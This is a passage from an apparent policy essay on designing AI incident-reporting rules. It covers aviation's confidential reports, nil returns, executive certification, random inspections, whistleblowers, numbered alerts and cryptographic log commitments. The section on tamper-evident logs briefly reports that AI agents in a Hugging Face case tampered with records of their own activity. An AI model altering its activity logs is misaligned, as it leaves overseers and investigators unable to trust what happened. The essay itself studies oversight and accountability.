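The FAA started a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call to ask for details. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it, and keep no record of the name. They alert the FAA to hazards and publish reports without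 identifying details.

FAA rules bar the agency from using such a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, a pilot who reported within ten days can show the stamped strip and usually avoid a penalty. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years.

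The case for doing something similar in AI is strong. A near miss causes no visible damage, so a regulator may be able to learn of it only from the people involved, who have the most to lose by reporting it. Wei and Heim found that systems designed both to teach safety lessons and to punish those responsible are rare, because fear of fines keeps people from reporting. Publicity can also deter companies from reporting, since it often leads to lawsuits and lost customers. Confidentiality also lets engineers explain a failure candidly, including weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

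Keeping incident reports confidential may deprive outsiders of little information. In the earlier example of 1,000 developers, 60 owed a report and 54 filed one, which the agency kept confidential. If the agency published the reports and only 20 of the 60 filed as a result, it would lose 34 reports that could have prevented accidents. An outsider's estimate of the probability that a silent developer had an incident would fall only from 30% to 29%, because most incidents were never reportable. If publication deterred reporting that much, even outsiders who want information, such as journalists, might prefer confidentiality.

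Publishing the number of reports each developer files could also hurt the more careful companies. A developer that monitors its models closely may report twelve near misses in a year, while a careless one reports none. If readers take the lower number as a sign of safety, the careful developer has a reason to monitor less. Moran's bill responds to these concerns by keeping reports out of court and forbidding governments to use them to regulate the developer that filed them. Officials could still use the reports to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, and could punish the underlying conduct if they had independent evidence of it.

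Aviation's system is a limited model for AI, though. It protects individuals, and NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. A frontier developer is much harder to hide among a dozen, because a few technical details may identify it. Aviation also has compulsory accident reports and public investigations, so pilots can't use a confidential report to keep a crash out of the record. The state AI laws make confidential filing the normal route for even the most serious incidents.

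The aviation safety reports NASA collects can't show how often mistakes happen. People file them voluntarily, so a drop in reports could mean safer flying or less interest in filing. The reports are still adequate for finding hazards, which is what NASA uses them for.

Wei and Heim suggest that governments with more than one goal may need more than one system. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers. For AI, one system could collect confidential reports of near misses and protect the people who make them, while a separate mandatory system could cover serious incidents and leave some public record.

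### Proof of filing without the contents

A regulator can keep a report's contents secret and still prove that somebody filed it. NASA does this privately by returning a stamped strip to the person who filed the report. It is unclear whether a regulator could provide such proof publicly.

Whether a public filing record reveals incidents depends on when developers must file. If they report only after an incident, a public note that Birch filed a report reveals that Birch had one. If every developer must file a sealed return each quarter, with or without an incident, the same note reveals only that Birch met the deadline, and Alder's entry would look identical. The developers whose confidentiality the law is meant to protect would lose almost none of it, and only a missing return would attract attention.

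In the example of 1,000 developers, six were hiding a reportable incident, so a reader with no other information would put the chance that any given developer was hiding one at 0.6%. Suppose three of the six now skip their returns and three file false ones, while ten honest developers miss the deadline through carelessness. Of the 13 developers with blank entries, three, or 23%, are hiding an incident. Among the 987 that filed, the share is 0.3%. A blank entry is therefore a good reason to ask questions, though it is far from proof of guilt.

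A public register of receipts could accidentally reveal what developers reported. An urgent report due within 72 hours should get no public receipt, because the receipt's timing would reveal that an incident had occurred. The developer would report the incident again in its next quarterly return, which would get a receipt like every other developer's. The register should also omit the length of each return, since a return with no incidents would be shorter.

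A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each return, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the regulator released the return years later, readers could confirm that nobody had rewritten it. The developer would need to add a secret random number to each return before computing the code. Otherwise, anyone could compute the code for the standard sentence "no incidents" and see which developers' codes matched.

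Public receipts can show outsiders which companies complied, but not which had incidents. If Alder and Birch have both filed, a reader can't tell from the receipts which one had a model break into a stranger's servers. So Arnold and Llerena's complaint that society gets little back from confidential reports still applies. The regulator could partly address it by publishing delayed totals or lessons from past incidents. But there are so few frontier developers that even a total may identify a company if people already suspect which one was involved.

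The FRONTIER Act would need only modest changes to provide such receipts. It already has a public register of large developers and a confidential quarterly summary. Congress could require each summary to state the number of critical safety incidents, even if it is zero, and have the Commerce Department put the date it received the summary next to the developer's name in the register.

### Too many useless reports?

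Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute who opposes much AI regulation, objects that broad reporting mandates yield little useful data. The objection is a serious one for wide definitions because companies that fear penalties may report every oddity to be safe, leaving officials to find the few reports that matter. Bommasani and colleagues, who support incident reporting, also acknowledge that events are hard to define and that governments may lack the staff to monitor reports.

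Suppose an agency can investigate 50 reports a year and picks them at random. Under a narrow rule, it receives 60 reports, 20 of them about serious problems, and investigates about 17 of the serious ones. Under a broad rule, it receives 2,000 reports, 40 of them about serious problems, and investigates about one of the serious ones. The broad rule brings in twice as many serious reports but makes the agency much less likely to investigate any given one. Moran's bill would face this risk because it covers capabilities and near misses as well as actual incidents.

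Good triage would help, since a sensible agency wouldn't choose reports at random. Developers could state severity first on a standard form and send minor events as quarterly totals instead of individual reports. Those totals would reveal little about any one event, but officials could use them to set an expected rate and compare developers against it, as they do with paralysis counts in polio surveillance.

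Thierer's objection has less force against nil reports and receipts. An official can read a return of "none" in seconds, and a clerk can quickly update a list of filing dates. The developer does most of the work, because it has to search its records before filing. That search is a burden, but without it the developer can't know whether it has anything to report.

### The proposals side by side

The table covers the plans that describe reporting in enough detail to compare. It leaves out MONITOR and SAFE, which rely mainly on approval and inspection. The entries for FRONTIER describe the July text.

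| Proposal | Is anything due when nothing happens? | Do outsiders know who owes reports? | What is published, and when? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid reporting (Dixon and Frase) | No, unless automated data collection is continuous | No register proposed | Details left to later work | An independent agency, after significant incidents |
| UK public-sector reporting (Shaffer Shane) | Only if each tool's record had to state "none" | Yes, for tools with a published record | Possibly the incident reports | A government body |
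| National-security regime (Ortega) | Yes, a safety case before release | Largely, because the systems are public | Notices go to an agency, with no public version specified | An agency with access to the system |
| Securities disclosure (Social Science Research Council) | Yes, an annual report | Yes, listed companies | The annual report, on a fixed date | Securities regulators; executives certify |
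| FRONTIER Act | Yes, audits and risk summaries, but no nil incident report | Only large developers that have registered | Redacted audits each year; incident totals go to Congress and the President | Auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No | Yes, if regulations name the developers | Nothing | Commerce Department, with subpoenas |

Dixon and Frase's three channels, Wei and Heim's seven dimensions and Moran's bill do not address silence. Ortega's plan helps an agency interpret silence but does little for outsiders. FRONTIER would expose a missing audit but not a missing incident report. Securities disclosure comes closest to making silence informative to outsiders, but only for listed companies and only if regulators add a specific question about AI incidents.

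## The designs compared, and how a "nothing to report" statement can be checked

A nil report is useful only if developers are less willing to file a false one than to keep quiet. The worked example below shows how much the report's usefulness depends on that difference. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI.

### What each design tells an outsider

Let q = 0.2 be the probability that a developer has a reportable incident in a given quarter, and c = 0.8 the probability that it reports an incident it has noticed. Assume for now that it notices every incident. If reports are confidential, an outsider sees no report whether or not an incident occurred. There is an 80% chance that there was no incident, a 16% chance that there was one and the developer reported it confidentially, and a 4% chance that there was one and the developer didn't report it. The outsider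 therefore has no reason to change their initial 20% estimate of the chance of an incident.

If the regulator publishes the reports, the 16% becomes visible. Silence then covers only the 80% and the 4%, so the chance that it hides an incident is 4/84, or 4.8%.

Now suppose every developer must publish either an incident report or a nil report each quarter, and a developer that knows of an incident files a false nil report with probability f. The chance of an incident behind a nil report is

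P(incident | nil report) = qf / (qf + 1 − q).

At f = 0.2 this is 4.8%, the same as for silence under public reporting, because every developer that would have stayed silent now lies instead. At f = 0.05 it is 1.2%. The improvement comes entirely from developers that would stay silent but would not lie.

But developers don't notice every incident. If they notice a share d, those that missed one file an honest nil report that happens to be wrong, and the formula becomes

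P(incident | nil report) = q(1 − d + df) / [q(1 − d + df) + 1 − q].

| What the outsider sees | Incidents noticed (d) | False nil reports (f) | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, confidential reports | 100% | – | 20% |
| Silence, public reports | 100% | – | 4.8% |
| Nil report | 100% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Nil report | 100% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Nil report | 50% | 5% | 11.6% |
| Nil report | 50% | 0% | 11.1% |
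| Nil report | 90% | 5% | 3.5% |

When developers miss half of their incidents, the 1.2% rises to 11.6%. Ending all lying would then lower it only to 11.1%, while noticing nine incidents in ten would lower it to 3.5%. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend more on how well developers look for incidents than on whether they file.

The formula also shows how much the incentive to look less, described earlier, could weaken nil reports. Suppose developers notice every incident at first, and a new penalty for false nil reports then cuts f from 20% to 5% but also leads them to monitor less well. If they now notice fewer than 84% of incidents, a nil report is less reassuring than it was before the penalty.

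### Are people more reluctant to lie than to stay silent?

Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, compared lying with staying silent in online experiments with 3,615 people. A sender saw a wheel segment that was red, blue or hidden, then sent a message to a receiver, who guessed the color. The receiver earned £2 for a correct guess and £1 for a wrong one. The sender earned £2 whenever the receiver guessed red, so they had a reason to mislead when the segment was blue. Some senders chose between the truth and the lie "The segment is RED", while others chose between the truth and a blank message. The blank message was a credible excuse because senders whose segment was hidden also sent one.

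Of the senders who could use silence, 54% used it to deceive. Allowing for their beliefs and backgrounds, they were 12.5 percentage points more likely to deceive than senders who could deceive only by lying outright. People find lying harder than misleading by silence, but the difference is modest. If developers behaved like these senders, replacing silence with a nil report would cut f from 20% to about 15%, and the chance of an incident behind a nil report would fall from 4.8% to 3.7%. Reducing that chance to 1.2% would take more than developers' reluctance to lie.

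In a second experiment, senders knew that the receiver would later learn whether the sender had seen the color. The share deceiving by silence fell to 45%, and the gap between silence and lying was no longer statistically significant. Silence had appealed to senders partly because nobody could prove it was deliberate. The two experiments ran seven weeks apart, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that later exposure discourages concealment, whether by silence or by lying.

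These senders never had to choose directly between silence and a lie, whereas a developer facing a filing deadline would. In *Enjoy the Silence* (Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, 2007), the sender could tell the truth, lie, or pay to say nothing, which is closer to the position of a developer that risks a late-filing penalty. Alempaki and colleagues list it among several games in which senders often stayed silent instead of lying. All of this evidence comes from individuals playing for small sums, and a company that decides through its managers and lawyers may behave differently.

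The receivers' behavior is more worrying. Allowing for the same kinds of differences, they were about 25 percentage points less likely to guess red after a blank message than after a direct lie, even though they thought senders were equally likely to deceive in both cases. Many seem to have believed what the message said.

A false nil report may therefore mislead more people than silence would. Suppose, for illustration, that silence reassures 55% of readers and a nil report reassures 80%. False nil reports would then mislead fewer readers overall only if they were at least 31% rarer than silent concealment. The reluctance to lie in the experiment would make them only about 23% rarer. True nil reports rightly reassure people, so this comparison doesn't settle whether to require nil reports. But it is a strong argument against requiring them without any way to check them.

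The regulator can limit false reassurance by adding the monitoring statement suggested earlier to the required wording, as in "We found no incidents, and our monitoring covered 40% of internal agent sessions."

### A signature from someone who could go to prison

The usual model for personal certification is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a US listed company must sign each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's system for bringing important information to their attention. An executive who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

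A signature lowers f because the benefits of hiding an incident go mostly to the company, while the signer bears the risk personally. A $1 million fine means little to a frontier developer, but its head of safety would take the threat of a criminal charge seriously. None of the three state AI laws requires such a signature on an incident report. The law the Illinois General Assembly passed requires large developers to name three contacts, but only to receive officials' inquiries.

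Proving what a signer knew is difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley. He said his subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A certificate limited to the signer's own knowledge also gives the signer a reason to ask few questions.

A case from New York is closer to incident reporting. The state's Department of Financial Services requires companies it regulates to report certain cybersecurity breaches within 72 hours and to certify each year that they complied with its rules. Residential Mortgage Services, a Maine lender, did not report a breach of an employee's email account. According to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*, the company still certified that it had complied throughout 2019, and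 the department learned of the breach only by examining the company. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the lender filed the certificate during that examination.

The lender's certificate was wrong partly because the lender had never fully investigated the breach and so did not know whether the inbox held customers' private data. One case can't show how often certification works, since outsiders can't tell when a company has reported an incident because its executive refused to sign a false statement. But this case shows that a company may sign a false certificate even when it faces an examination.

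New York's AI office is in the same department, so its officials can draw on that experience. They could require the signer to list what staff searched, over which dates, and who approved each decision not to report. A signer who had not ordered a search would then have to admit that or describe a search that never happened.

### Inspections that developers can't predict

An inspector can catch a false nil report and also find incidents that the developer missed. A developer that cares only about money will lie if it gains more than a × s × F, where a is the chance of an inspection, s is the chance that an inspection uncovers a hidden incident, and F is the fine. If inspectors visit one developer in four each year and find half of what is hidden, the fine must be at least eight times the gain to deter lying. At the Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation, such inspections would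 deter a developer only if hiding the incident was worth less than $125,000.

Frontier developers are few enough for inspectors to visit all of them every year. The dates should still be random, because a developer that knows the date can tidy up beforehand.

The best-known field evidence comes from the economist Benjamin Olken's experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, published in 2007. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. When officials told some villages that an audit was certain, missing spending fell by about eight percentage points, though much of it remained. Independent engineers estimated the missing spending by digging up samples of the roads. The threat of an audit would probably work on AI companies too, but the size of the effect may differ, and engineers can measure a road more easily than inspectors can define an AI incident.

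The closest thing in the AI laws is the Illinois audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the results. The auditor's report must describe the methods used and the information reviewed, so readers can judge how thoroughly the auditor looked.

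The developer chooses the auditor, who visits once a year by appointment. The developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. It then sends the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report, so officials may not see everything the auditor wrote.

The audit's other weakness is that it does not cover the duty to report incidents. Yet Illinois can accept a federal rule as a substitute for its own only if that rule requires independent audits of both risk assessments and "critical safety incident reporting." Illinois could hold its own audits to the same standard by extending them to the whole Act.

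Even a thorough auditor can read only a sample of the logs. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen sessions and finds no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if an auditor finds no incidents in 10,000 of a developer's million sessions, there could still have been about 300 incidents in total. Searching the logs for warning signs is more efficient than reading them at random, but the result then depends on how good the search is.

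Inspectors could measure the detection rate, d, by planting fake incidents in the logs and counting how many the developer's monitors catch. If they catch 45 of 50, readers can estimate d at roughly 90%, provided the fakes resemble real incidents. Publishing this score would also counter the incentive to monitor less, because a developer that cut back its monitoring would get a worse score even if it filed only nil reports.

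### Employees who know the statement is false

Some employees already know about incidents that inspectors would have to find. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Such figures can cover only discovered fraud, so they don't show how much stayed hidden. But they suggest that a regulator relying on auditors alone would miss the more productive source.

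A public nil report makes whistleblowing easier. Under today's confidential systems, an engineer at Cedar who knows about the incident may assume that the legal department reported it. If Cedar publishes a statement that it found no incidents, every employee who worked on this one learns that the company has lied.

A false nil report is much more likely to be exposed if many employees know it is false. If three employees know and each has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 14%. If 20 know, it is 64%. Employees don't decide independently, and each may wait for someone else to go first, so 64% is probably too high. Still, requiring the head of each relevant team to sign a supporting statement before the chief executive signs the nil report would increase the number of people a lying company had to keep quiet.

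The Illinois law's whistleblower section protects staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who sees such an incident must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments that removed contractors from California's protections also weakened safeguards. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to contractors, former employees and the staff of outside evaluators. The events of 2026 support this proposal, since a testing vendor knew about incidents at several developers before the public did.

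Money is another obstacle. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures showing that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year in total pay, with 44% to 57% of it in company equity. An engineer who loses that job could miss out on $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. Ganz and Koch want the law to state explicitly that compensation for retaliation includes lost equity, and to give foreign workers temporary permission to stay if they would lose their visa by being fired.

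They also identify the belief that nothing will happen as the main deterrent to whistleblowing. EU law requires authorities to acknowledge a disclosure within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, and an American AI regulator could copy both deadlines at little cost. Whistleblowers can't report an incident that nobody at the company noticed, so they lower f far more than they raise d.

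### Numbering the alerts

Businesses number their invoices and checks in sequence so that an auditor can see when one is missing. A developer could do the same with monitoring alerts. Its software would number each alert as it appeared, before any manager could decide whether the event was serious. In its quarterly return, the developer would state that it had handled, say, alerts 4,101 to 4,388 and judged none of them reportable. An inspector could then pick any alert in that range and ask what had happened.

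This is also the best answer to vague definitions. If a developer can plausibly classify half of its serious incidents as below the threshold, it can file nil reports despite them without lying, so penalties for false statements will not help. A reader interested in serious incidents of any kind is then no better off than if the developer had missed that half, and the chance that a serious incident occurred, given a nil report, is again 11.6%.

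If alerts are numbered and listed, the developer has to record a decision about each one. The Illinois General Assembly requires a developer that reports an incident to explain why it qualifies, but officials would learn more from the developer's reasons for deciding that other events did not. A quarterly return could give those reasons for the ten events that came closest to qualifying. A clearer test would also reduce disagreement about which events qualify. Arnold and Llerena propose asking whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Events that were unexpected, or that revealed a safety or security failure, would be good candidates for reporting.

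Numbering can give away more than a regulator intends. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks. For August 1942 they arrived at 327, while conventional intelligence said 1,550, and German records later showed 342. Their basic formula works for any numbered series. If outsiders see k items and the highest number is m, the total is probably close to

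m + m/k − 1.

If a regulator published three incident reports numbered 4, 11 and 17, readers could estimate that about 22 existed. This would help them interpret silence, but a developer might object that it reveals that unfixed security problems exist. Numbering all developers' reports in one series would show the total without attributing reports to any developer. Alert numbers should go only to the regulator, because attackers could use them to infer how sensitive the monitoring is.

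No study appears to have tested whether numbering reduces concealment. Numbering also misses any event that triggers no alert, so a developer could keep an unbroken sequence by setting its monitors to flag very little.

### Showing that something was withheld

American courts have long experience with marked withholding. Before 1973, a person who sued a federal agency for records often had to argue about documents without knowing what they were. That year, in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a federal appeals court required the agency to produce an index that described the withheld material and matched each part to the legal exemption it claimed. A judge could then test the claims one at a time. Agencies have produced such indexes for half a century, which is some evidence that they can describe a secret document without revealing the secret. However, an agency usually produces an index only after being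 sued, and it can still refuse to confirm that any records exist.

An AI regulator could publish an index without waiting for anyone to sue. An entry might read "One incident report, withheld because it describes an unrepaired security flaw, review due in six months." In the worked example, such entries would let readers distinguish the 16% of cases in which the developer reported from the 4% in which it did not.

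The history of surveillance orders shows why the review date is important. Federal judges often seal orders that let police obtain a person's data from a technology company. The seal is supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts frequently forgot to lift it. He proposed a public cover sheet for every sealed order, listing the kind of data, the suspected crimes, the reason for the seal and how long it would last. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) explains that with the cover sheet, anyone could ask for the order once the seal expired.

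Another design would reveal less than a cover sheet. Courts, police and companies would post digital fingerprints of their documents to a public record that nobody can edit. Other cryptographic tools would let outsiders verify that a company had handed over only what a judge had ordered, and let judges compute national totals without showing each other their cases.

Suppose three developers had 0, 1 and 3 incidents and want to publish the total without revealing their individual counts. Each splits its count into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. The developer with 3 incidents might use 10, −12 and 5. Each developer then adds up the parts it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to 4, the true total, but no single part reveals anyone's count. A developer that entered a false zero would still make the total wrong.

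Frankle and colleagues showed that their methods could run fast enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. But MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* described the system as a proof of concept and reported that its designers were exploring a prototype with particular judges. The work is evidence that the calculations are practical, but it provides little evidence about whether institutions would adopt them.

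Outsiders also need to know that the withheld material was labelled correctly. An independent reviewer could compare a sample of entries with the full reports. In lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents but protect private ones. *Testable commitments* (Golle, Chow and Staddon, 2008) proposes a cryptographic check that a party has withheld only what it should, to spare judges some of the checking.

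Security is the most serious objection to any index. Promptly publishing an entry such as "unrepaired flaw" could send attackers looking for the flaw, especially if the entry named the developer. The regulator could group entries by quarter, leave out company names and delay the most sensitive entries until the developer had fixed the problem. Each step makes the index less useful, but outsiders still learn more from a late, anonymous entry than from no entry.

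### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Cryptographic commitments make it harder for a developer that files a false nil report to delete the evidence later. Software computes a fingerprint of each log entry, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until a single short code represents the whole log. The developer publishes that code at fixed intervals, perhaps every hour. If anyone changes an entry afterward, the log no longer matches the published code.

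An inspector can verify one entry without seeing the others, because the proof needs only one fingerprint from each level of the tree. Doubling the log adds one level, so a log of 80 million entries needs only about 27 fingerprints. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which the proof for a log of that size took 3 kilobytes. It also describes Certificate Transparency, the best evidence that the method works at scale. This system publicly records the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity, and it now protects billions of them.

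Publishing codes frequently leaves managers little time to hide an incident. If they decide on the third day to hide it, they are too late to remove it from a log whose code was published in the first hour. They can still destroy the log, but an inspector will then ask why they can't produce the records behind a code they have already published.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents with a hypothetical example. One agent finds a security problem, another recommends a fix, a person approves it, a third agent carries it out and a fourth checks the result. The company commits to six records of this process, including the approval and the exact command. If someone later edits a transcript, or an auditor doubts that the approval came before the fix, the company can compare the originals with the earlier codes. The scenario is untested, but the agents in the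 Hugging Face case did tamper with records of their own activity. Commitments would not have stopped the tampering, and would have helped investigators only if the software had captured each record before the agents altered it.

The codes must also be public. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI decisions and stresses that a local log is evidence rather than transparency. A company that controls the only copy of its codes could replace the log and the codes together. It could also show different versions to different people, unless they had a way to compare them.

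*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that the log record every input and output of each component, with timestamps and anonymized user identities. This is a lot of data, some of it private, so a regulator must also decide how long to keep it. To keep the contents private, the codes need secret random numbers, like those used in the fingerprinted returns described earlier.

Cryptography can't guarantee that a log is complete. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make records match real events. A developer that never logs its most dangerous tests can still publish valid codes for everything else. A log that nobody reads doesn't make detection more likely, though a later inspector can use it to find what the developer missed.

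### The designs against the five readings

The last six rows of the table below describe additions to a public nil report. Inspectors and whistleblowers help outsiders only if somebody publishes what they find.

| Design | Nothing happened | Nobody noticed | Below the threshold | Reported, not published | Reportable, not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential event-triggered reports | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
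| Public event-triggered reports | More likely, but unconfirmed | Looks like "nothing happened" | Looks like "nothing happened" | Ruled out if the regulator publishes everything | Looks like "nothing happened" |
| Public nil reports and a register | The developer says so | Produces an honest but wrong nil report | Produces an honest nil report | Ruled out if the regulator publishes everything | Produces a blank entry or a lie |
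| Signed certification | Makes a person answerable for the claim | Helps if the signer must describe the search | Helps if the signer must explain close calls | No help | Makes lying riskier |
| Random inspections | Support the claim | Can find incidents and measure what monitors miss | Can challenge the decision | No help | Can expose it |
| Whistleblower protection | Weak support, if nobody comes forward | Little help | Lets staff dispute the decision | Little help | Can expose it |
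| Numbered alerts | Show that monitors were running | No help if there was no alert | Put the decision on record | No help | Leave a gap or a false entry |
| Marked withholding | Can't be confused with a withheld report | No help | No help | Shows that a report exists | No help |
| Log commitments | Let a later search support the claim | Let a later search find the incident | Preserve the evidence | No help | Make deletion visible |
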